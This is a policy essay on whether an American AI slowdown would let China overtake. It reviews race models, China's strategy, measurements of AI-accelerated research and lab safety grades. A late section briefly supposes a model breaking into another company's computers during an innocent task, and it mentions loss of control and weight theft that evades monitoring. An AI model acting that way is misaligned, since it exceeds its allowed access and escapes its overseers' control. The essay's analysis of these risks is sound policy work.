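The pace China could sustain alone depends on how inventive its companies are, and they have developed important techniques of their own. DeepSeek devised a way to shrink the memory a model needs while it processes a long text, and a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute and compares several answers to the same question. *America First* credits Chinese companies with several techniques that American ones now rely on. A shortage of chips may encourage such inventions, since a company without enough chips for a bigger training run has good reason to try risky ideas that save compute.

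Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that Chinese labs will out-invent American ones, because testing ideas takes a lot of compute and the biggest advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. This is a good argument if both countries keep developing AI. But during a US pause, China wouldn't have to invent faster than the US normally does. Once it had caught up, any progress of its own would put it ahead.

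*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers now also build products on Chinese open-weight models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes an indirect route, in which Chinese companies allegedly extract abilities from American models through distillation and publish the weights of their own models, which Western companies then train further. Sequoia thinks that distillation speeds up the expensive last stretch to a near-frontier model, but that it doesn't explain all of China's lead in open-weight models.

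If the US did fall behind, its companies could study the Chinese models and pass them sooner than the table suggests, but only if Chinese companies kept publishing their best work. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) said that Chinese companies seemed to be moving away from open releases, and a company that had just taken the lead would have more reason to do so.

### Blocking the copying first

Anthropic thinks the US and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped distillation and closed the loopholes in the chip controls.

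Blocking distillation would also reduce pass-through, though. With a constant pass-through of 0.5, a 7-month lead would last through an American delay of up to 14 months, while a 12-month lead with no pass-through would last through only 12. But if the US paused and kept its models on sale, the delay might not slow China much until it caught up, after about 7 months. The 12-month lead is therefore safer against a pause. However, Anthropic was describing a lead the US might have by 2028, and Amodei wants to start slowing down before then.

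## Whether the rival speeds up in response

China could also choose to respond to an American slowdown, either by working harder (a positive r) or by easing off (a negative r). Economists and game theorists have modelled races like this for more than forty years. In many of their models, a follower tries harder as the gap narrows, but in some it stops racing once it has caught up.

### Buying speed with safety

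*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

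Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9 and the rival's is 0.6. A rival that takes no safety precautions scores 0.6, so the leader can give up as much as 0.3 for safety and still win. With the full 0.3 given to safety, its AI still has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, even though the leader started well ahead.

In the model, whether the rival would drop all its precautions depends on enmity, e, which runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind if another team succeeds, to 1, where another team's success is as bad as a disaster. If both teams know the gap, the leader's safety is the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 that is 0.3, as above. With e = 0.5 it is 0.6. The rival would then have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to win, which would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1. That is no better for the rival than letting the leader win, which has a 60% chance of a success worth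 0.5 to the rival.

In this example, a rule can narrow the gap in two ways. It could waste the leader's time and lower its capability to 0.8. At maximum enmity, the leader would then cut its safety to 0.2 and still win, but the risk of disaster would rise to 80%. Or the rule could make the leader devote 0.5 to safety, which would lower its score to 0.4. The rival could then win while keeping its own safety just under 0.2, and the risk of disaster would rise to just over 80%. Officials in Washington fear this outcome. With enmity at 0.5, the same requirement would change nothing, because the leader would already be devoting 0.6 to safety.

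More teams and more enmity generally make a disaster more likely. The effect of information is less obvious. The table gives the model's results for teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
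| Every team knows them all | 67% | 83% | 42% |

The percentages follow from the assumptions and aren't forecasts. Knowing a rival's capabilities is dangerous in this model because a leader that learns its rival is close will cut safety. But teams that learn they are far apart feel less pressure to do so. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) weighed these two effects in a related model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They found that races are usually less risky when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

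In Armstrong's model, a rival can speed up only by cutting safety, which limits how much it can respond. If a Chinese company devotes 5% of its effort to safety, dropping that work entirely would make it only about 5% faster.

### Rules in short and long races

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when a race needs regulation. In their model, players advance in rounds towards a large prize. Careful players move at normal speed and take a small loss. Careless players move faster, for example at 1.5 times that speed, but risk a setback that makes them lose everything.

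In a short race, the prize matters far more than anything players earn on the way. If everyone is careless, they all finish 1.5 times as fast but keep their winnings only if they avoid a setback. That is a bad bargain if the risk of a setback is above 0.33, since 1.5 × 0.67 is about 1. But a careless player who meets a careful one takes the whole prize, so in the model careful behaviour spreads by itself only if the risk is above 0.78. This gives three cases:

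- Below 0.33, a rule backfires, because it slows everyone down to avoid a risk that is worth taking.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78, a rule helps, because players would be better off if they were all careful but competition makes them careless.
- Above 0.78, a rule does nothing, because players are careful anyway.

In a long race, players care more about their earnings in each round, and careful behaviour tends to prevail unless the risk is low. Strict rules can then do harm, and under some conditions a government should encourage players to take more risks.

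These results are about rules that bind everyone in the race. In the middle case, an American law alone could leave the US taking precautions while China reached advanced AI first. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) gives some reason to hope that a regulator needn't reach everyone. In its simulations, careless behaviour was much less common in networks where a few players had many more connections than the rest, and the paper suggests that regulators could concentrate on an influential minority. In AI, though, some of that minority is Chinese, so an American law might not reach them.

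### Level rivals and distant followers

Economists have modeled how rivals respond to each other in races for patents. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds luck to the race. The leader then works harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap shrinks. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987), both firms likewise work harder if the follower catches up.

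These models suggest that r is positive if a rule shrinks the American lead from 7 months to 4, because a Chinese company with a better chance of winning has more reason to invest. American companies would normally work harder too, but a rule that caps their research stops them.

In some models of races, even a small lead makes the follower give up. According to *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that isn't far behind may instead stay in and try a risky move that could let it catch up. Chinese AI companies haven't given up, probably because coming second in AI can still make money. A firm that loses a patent race may get nothing, whereas Moonshot can sell an AI model that is several months behind Anthropic's.

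Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied governments that have to decide whether to use a dangerous new technology before they understand it. How the follower behaves depends on how far behind it is and how much it fears losing:

- A follower with little chance of winning holds back, and so does one that could live with losing.
- A capable follower that badly wants to win cuts corners, because it has little hope of winning safely.
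- If that capable follower draws level, it becomes more careful, because it can now compete without taking as much risk.

A rule that narrows the gap could therefore make China either more reckless or more careful. If China is so far behind that it has almost no chance of winning, catching up a little might tempt it to take big risks. If it is already close and taking such risks, catching up might make it more cautious. China looks more like the second case, since the gap is 4 to 8 months and each government calls the other a threat. But the model holds the growth rate of knowledge fixed, so it can show a follower using AI recklessly but not one speeding up its research.

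### A rival that stops when it is level

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), prompted by Amodei's September essay, models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the US and China.

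If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If the risk is high enough, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races, so endless racing isn't stable. At levels in between, both firms might race or both might slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do.

The follower goes at full speed until it catches up with the leader, which waits for it, sometimes after racing a little further. Both firms then slow to the speed of safety research. In this model r is 0, because the follower was already going as fast as it could, but the leader still loses its whole lead. Someone who mainly fears loss of control would call that a success, while someone who wants the US to be first would see it as the failure that Johnson and Bessent warned about.

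In one of the paper's examples, the leader slows down, lets its rival catch up and then finds that the rival won't stop. Its payoff is 0.3396, only about 1.5% lower than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start. The loss would be much larger if the first to finish could dominate the other, a possibility this model leaves out. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide new models for long enough can build up a lead before its rival notices. This is an argument for the outside evaluators that Amodei wants.

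Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, consider governments that can either race to superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. What the governments do depends largely on how bad they think losing control would be compared with the benefit of winning:

- If both think it would be bad enough, both pause.
- If neither does, both race, especially when they are nearly level.
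- In some cases both would rather pause together than race, but each is afraid that the other will cheat.
- In others the leader pauses and the follower races, because the follower sees a chance to overtake and worries less about catastrophe.

Bessent's "the Chinese won't pause" describes only the last of the four cases, and a change in Beijing's beliefs about the danger could make one of the others apply instead. In this model, a rule that shrinks the American lead could make things worse, because two governments are most tempted to race when they are nearly level.

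People may not behave as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with 338 participants, who played a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices also added to the player's risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Contrary to the study's prediction, players chose the unsafe option just as often at 60% as at 90%. The other player did seem to matter, since people took more risks when they were behind and after their opponent had taken one.

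If governments behaved like these players, an American slowdown would lead China to race less hard, because China would be less far behind and would see its rival being careful. The patent models predict the opposite. But people playing for small payments have little in common with China's leaders, and the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that a state that holds back makes its opponents substantially less likely to race, partly because racing changes their incentives and may wrongly convince them that mutual restraint is impossible. This is plausible if the rival is racing out of fear, but less convincing for a Chinese company that wants customers, because a slower OpenAI would be easier to beat.

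All these models leave out things that matter for the forecast. Most treat each country as a single player, although each has several companies competing with one another. Few allow for a follower that learns from the leader's work, so they leave out pass-through. And a follower can't always speed up when it wants to. Chinese developers are short of chips, which may limit them more than lack of effort does.

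### What China is trying to build

China's reaction also depends on whether it is racing for advanced AI at all. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that Chinese policymakers don't aim for AGI and instead want to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. He described China as racing to make models cheaper to run, get more people using them, and put AI into robots, cars and other machines.

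China's main policy, AI Plus, promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, science, education and government services. The State Council set out the plan in August 2025, with targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It set no date for reaching human-level AI.

China's spending doesn't seem to be aimed at reaching advanced AI first. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, Chan said, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. China also has a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, and robotics is one of its key targets. A government determined to get there first would probably have put more of its money into computing power for a few leading laboratories.

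Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI and that China couldn't follow others forever. He said its main problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues note that the American Enterprise Institute cited that plan as evidence that an American moratorium would give China the advantage.

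DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba also compete with one another for customers, engineers and scarce chips. An American slowdown wouldn't remove that pressure, so there is little reason to expect these companies to slow down voluntarily. It also wouldn't add much pressure, because a company that already fears losing customers to a Chinese rival is probably working about as fast as its chips and money allow.

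If Beijing isn't racing to advanced AI yet, it is less likely to react to a small change in the American lead. But it also has more room to speed up if it later decides to race, because it could move the money, chips and people now spread across AI Plus into frontier research.

### How China answered the slowdown debate

Chinese officials and commentators mostly treated Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back, understandably, since he also asked for tighter chip controls. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry joined the criticism within two days.

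The experts Qi interviewed for the state-run Global Times doubted that any slowdown would happen. "No company will actually slow down," said Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who thought American companies wanted others to slow down while they kept going. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't bought them an overwhelming lead.

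A state newspaper chooses which experts to quote, so these remarks are better evidence of what Beijing wants people to hear than of what it believes. But if Chinese leaders do think the slowdown is a trick, they won't slow down in return or see a chance to overtake. A binding American law with outside inspectors would be harder to dismiss than a chief executive's essay, so it would be more likely to make China either slow down or speed up.

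There are also signs that Beijing takes the danger seriously:

- Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in 2025 about "reckless competition among countries", in remarks that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).
- Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.
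- The head of China's Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, according to Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*.
- Chinese readers follow Western warnings about AI closely. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, describes how an influential WeChat account gave an earlier essay by Amodei a faithful and even admiring summary, although the essay called the Communist Party a threat.

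None of this commits China to slowing down. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, but it would rather lead an international system than join an American one. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The 29 founding members include Russia and Brazil but not the US, Britain or the European Union, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026). The article also notes that a country doing as well in AI as China is doesn't usually agree to slow down.

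### Aims can change quickly

The main objection to relying on AI Plus is that a government can change its priorities much faster than a rival can reverse a long pause. Five weeks after Sputnik, the US changed its own priorities and gave the Army permission to launch a satellite.

China sped up its chip development in response to American restrictions. It had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but Chan says that two rounds of restrictions, the first on Huawei and its suppliers and the second on advanced chips starting in 2022, "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". He compares the result to the Manhattan Project. Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90% of the market before 2023.

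American successes can have the same effect. At a match in China in May 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Ke Jie, the world's best Go player. Two months later Beijing published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment".

In both cases, though, China was responding to feeling vulnerable, because the US had cut off its supplies or shown that it was ahead. There is no comparable example of China speeding up because the US had slowed down. If the US paused and also tightened chip controls, which is roughly what Slotkin wants, China might respond mainly to the controls.

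If Washington paused its own companies because their next models might be powerful enough to threaten the country, Beijing would also learn that American officials believed such models were within reach. It might then try to build one first, or it might decide that the danger was real and slow down too. Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, which DigiChina's *Forum* took as a further sign of how much the government now cares about AI. China's leaders could therefore change course quickly.

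### How much time China could gain

A small increase in China's speed matters more the longer it lasts. Suppose the US leads by 7 months. China would then reach advanced AI in 19 months if the US takes 12, or in 31 months if the US takes 24. The table shows how many months China would gain (r) by working faster from today.

| Increase in China's speed | China due in 19 months | China due in 31 months |
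|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 43% | 5.7 | 9.3 |

Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. This roughly implies that working 10% faster requires about 20% more compute for research, and working 25% faster requires about 55% more. A Chinese company could free up 20% more compute for research by serving fewer customers, but it would struggle to find 55% more without many more chips. The AlphaGo plan and the chip drive both show that Beijing can announce a new goal in months but needs years to build the industry to meet it.

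The last row shows what could happen if Beijing made two companies of equal size pool their research. Without any new chips, the combined project would have twice as much compute as either company and, by the same estimate, would work about 43% faster. If advanced AI were two years away for the US, the merger could erase a 7-month American lead even if nothing delayed the US. In practice, combining rival teams would take some time, and China would lose the benefit of having several companies try different ideas.

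Washington therefore has most reason to worry about a forced merger, though Beijing has so far shown no sign of planning one. A testing law that delays American companies by a few weeks would give Beijing little reason to start, so r is probably close to 0 for such a law. A year-long pause announced as a matter of national survival is much more likely to change Beijing's plans, and r could then be several months in either direction.

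## Whether a few months decide the outcome

A lead of a few months matters more when AI research is moving faster. Suppose research runs at three times its old speed once AI systems do most of it, and the US enters this fast phase six months before China. In those six months, American companies make as much progress as they used to make in 18. When China enters the fast phase, it is still six months behind by the calendar, but its models are 18 months behind at the old pace.

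A three-month delay could therefore set a country back by either three or nine months of ordinary progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models with a much larger speedup, in which automated AI research produces many years of progress within months.

### How much AI has sped up research

The best outside evidence comes from the testing nonprofit METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Overall, METR estimated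 that the pace had roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Readers also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

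*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software, which gets more out of the same compute. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that pace takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as fast, while the company's staff informally report 12 times.

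Earlier evidence pointed to smaller gains. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have made its researchers more than twice as productive. Respondents to a survey METR (2026) published in May typically said AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Models have improved since then, so Cotra could still be right, but her figure depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with compute.

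In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) questions METR's 80% figure. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Once he counts that extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If he is right, capping research compute would be an effective way to slow a company, and a country with plenty of chips would have a large advantage.

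Anthropic also tracks how much of its research AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed opening other companies' progress to the same kind of public scrutiny. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that it did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

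The 26% doesn't measure speed. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about a third faster. AI helps with most of the other work too, so the gain is probably larger. Having people check a sample of the ratings would also be useful, since Claude was rating Claude.

Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

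### When AI might take over the research

The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By their definition, AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. This is narrower than advanced AI because it covers only AI research. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a higher bar than advanced AI.

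They used several methods to forecast the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
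| Tom Davidson's simple model, which assumes software can keep improving itself without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, using only runs in which AI now speeds up progress 1.7 times | February 2027 |

The 1.7 in the last row is their reading of METR's report. The full model gives a later date if its runs must also match a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026.

The methods agree fairly well, but several of them depend on data from Anthropic, so an error there would affect them together. The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's own scenario, AI 2027. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and slightly more confidence. By November, the speed-up from AI was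 5 months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model in August gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer. They were surprised within three months and could be surprised again, in either direction.

If they are right about 2027, a law that Congress passed next year might take effect at about the time the fast phase begins.

### Slowing down before or after the speed-up

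Suppose the US leads China by six months, then halts research for eight months while China continues. In the fast phase, the US works at three times the old speed, but China works at only one and a half times the old speed because it has fewer chips to run AI researchers on.

If the halt begins just as the US reaches the fast phase, China reaches that phase six months later and keeps going. When the halt ends, China is ahead by three months of progress at the old pace. The US passes it two months later, so China has been ahead for four months in all. If the US instead waits six months before halting, it has made 18 months of progress by then. China makes 12 during the halt, so the US is still ahead when it ends.

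The later halt works better only because the US has more compute. If China also tripled its speed, it would be six months of progress ahead at the end of either halt, and the US would not catch up unless something else changed.

Waiting is also dangerous, because the US would have to go through six months of very fast progress before it stopped to check whether it could control the results. Amodei wants to avoid this. Lifland and his co-authors add that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model's weights.

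A government that wanted to time a slowdown would also need to know when the fast phase was starting. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in response but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes later, so a model could become a much better researcher without its loss changing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure with direct tests.

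A speed-up in China would be even harder to spot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR included internal models, and American officials have no such access to the internal models at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

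### Regaining speed with more chips

Parrack thinks a leader with more compute could recover from a slowdown, because its chips can run more automated researchers and more experiments at once. This advantage should grow as people do less of the research. The Decoder reported that Anthropic has described a future of full recursive self-improvement in which only compute limits the pace.

His estimate of the advantage looks reasonable by Tadepalli's formula, which he took from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In it, software progress is proportional to

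labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a leading American company has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival but the same labour, it makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. If it also runs 3.5 times as many equally useful AI researchers, it makes progress 3.5 times as fast. Parrack assumes 1.9 times, near the bottom of this range, because adding researchers gives diminishing returns.

Some bottlenecks could reduce the advantage further. Researchers often need the result of one large experiment before they can design the next, so extra chips don't let them run both at once. People may also have to approve important decisions. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. Even if there is none, that is better evidence of whether research will speed up than of how much faster the company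 with more chips will be.

The follower's head start is a bigger problem. Suppose China enters the fast phase first and needs T months from there to reach advanced AI. If the US is 1.9 times as fast at every stage, it needs T / 1.9 months, so it wins only if it enters the fast phase less than about 0.47T months after China. If bottlenecks cut the US speed advantage to 1.3 times, the limit falls to about 0.23T months.

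| Time China needs from the fast phase to advanced AI | How late the US can be if 1.9 times as fast | How late if 1.3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 months | 0.7 months |
| 6 months | 2.8 months | 1.4 months |
| 12 months | 5.7 months | 2.8 months |
| 24 months | 11.4 months | 5.5 months |

If the US had a 7-month lead and paused for 12 months, it would fall 5 months behind China, assuming China kept its pace. With Parrack's advantage of 1.9, the US would still win if China needed a year to get from the fast phase to advanced AI, but not if China needed six months. With an advantage of 1.3, the US would lose in both cases.

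More chips therefore help a late leader least when the fast phase is short, because the leader has little time to use them. A few months also matter most in that case.

### Whether being first lasts

Even if a few months decide who is first, the winner might not stay ahead for long. In *Strange Loop Canon*, Krishnan suggested asking what each side gains or loses. He wrote that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, a US that lost the race would end up like Europe, which he thought was "not that bad", but that "losing is forever" if AI becomes godlike.

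The strongest version of the second possibility is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other areas large enough for "complete world domination". The first country to reach advanced AI would use it to build still better AI, then turn the results into weapons, cyberattacks or economic power before its rival could respond. Even a brief lead might be enough if the country used it to stop its rival's AI programme. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner of a "decisive economic and military advantage".

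Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the case for racing holds only if such an AI is possible, the US can build it soon, American dominance would be a good thing, and racing is still the best policy after China has reacted. He doubts that the US could turn better technology into control of China at an acceptable moral cost. The US was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the governments it wanted. Even the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have driven off people who tried to make contact, with only Stone Age technology.

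The island is a weak example, as Mateusz partly concedes, because no powerful country has much to gain from conquering it. The wars are better evidence, but they show how hard it is to govern a hostile country. Disabling a rival's data centres would be a much smaller task, though it could start a war. Mateusz also describes an outcome between domination and parity, in which the US could win a war with heavy losses or bargain from a stronger position, but couldn't dictate terms. He complains that people who favour racing rarely explain what the US would do with its lead.

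A lead could also disappear because the follower copies quickly, as DeepSeek did when it produced a reasoning model four months after OpenAI's. Or the follower might improve faster. One of Strange Loop Canon's readers argued that if several companies achieve recursive self-improvement, the one that improves fastest will win, even if it starts a few months late. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every two months, and the follower starts from the same level six months later but doubles every month and a half. The leader is eight times as capable when the follower starts, but the follower catches up 18 months later.

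But 18 months is a long time to have the most capable AI in the world. The same reader acknowledged that a winner could secure a monopoly by buying up all the chips. The faster growth rate is also just an assumption, and the country with more compute seems more likely to have the faster rate.

Slow adoption is another reason to doubt that a short lead would be decisive. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on change in people and organisations than on AI's capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic similarly said in June that even self-improving AI couldn't speed up finding out what a drug does over decades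 of use. If factories, hospitals and armies take years to reorganise around a new model, a rival that gets a similar model six months later has lost little.

This is convincing for most of the economy but less so for hacking and AI research, where a company or an intelligence agency can start using a new model within days, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. If a lead of a few months gives a country a lasting advantage, it will probably be because the country used those months to break into its rival's systems or build its next model.

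## How well American and Chinese developers control their models

Being first is worth much less to a country whose companies can't control what they build. The leading American companies test more and publish more than Chinese ones, but most of the evidence is about misuse, meaning whether a model will help someone who wants to do harm. The bigger danger from advanced AI is loss of control, and a company can be good at preventing misuse without being good at keeping control of its models. A model could refuse every request for help with a bomb and still break into another company's computers while working on an innocent task. The evidence therefore gives only limited support to the assumption, common among people who want the US to win, that American companies would handle advanced AI more safely.

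### What the companies publish

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that only 3 of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of the previous year, and that none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter chip controls on them, so it has a commercial interest in making them look careless. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted models instead of labs and reached a similar result. It could match published safety results to only 31 of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Nine of those 31 had results by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

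The 3.6% figure probably makes Chinese companies look worse than they are. They release many small models and minor updates that hardly need their own safety reports, and they may have tested some models in private. Chinese law also requires them to test public chatbots, though mainly for banned content. But if a company keeps its results private, outsiders can't tell whether it looked for dangerous abilities.

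Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. The table shows some results for the American and Chinese companies. "Existential safety" covers internal monitoring, safety research and plans for controlling much more capable AI.

| | Overall score (A+ is 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
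| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |

The three leading American companies finished well ahead of the Chinese ones, but xAI finished below both Z.ai and Alibaba. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. So how safe an American win would be depends a good deal on which company wins. The index doesn't cover Moonshot, although its Kimi K3 was one of China's best models of 2026.

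The institute isn't a neutral judge, because it has campaigned for a pause since 2023 and its index gives companies credit for answering its own survey. xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer it. The graders relied mostly on public documents, so a careful but secretive company would get a bad grade. The institute gave the graders a guide to Chinese regulation to reduce this bias against Chinese companies.

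The index also does not grade how well companies guard their models' weights, because they rarely disclose what they spend on it. Parrack doubts that the leading American labs could keep out a determined government. If he is right, China could obtain an American model without the monitoring and staff meant to keep it under control.

### Resistance to misuse

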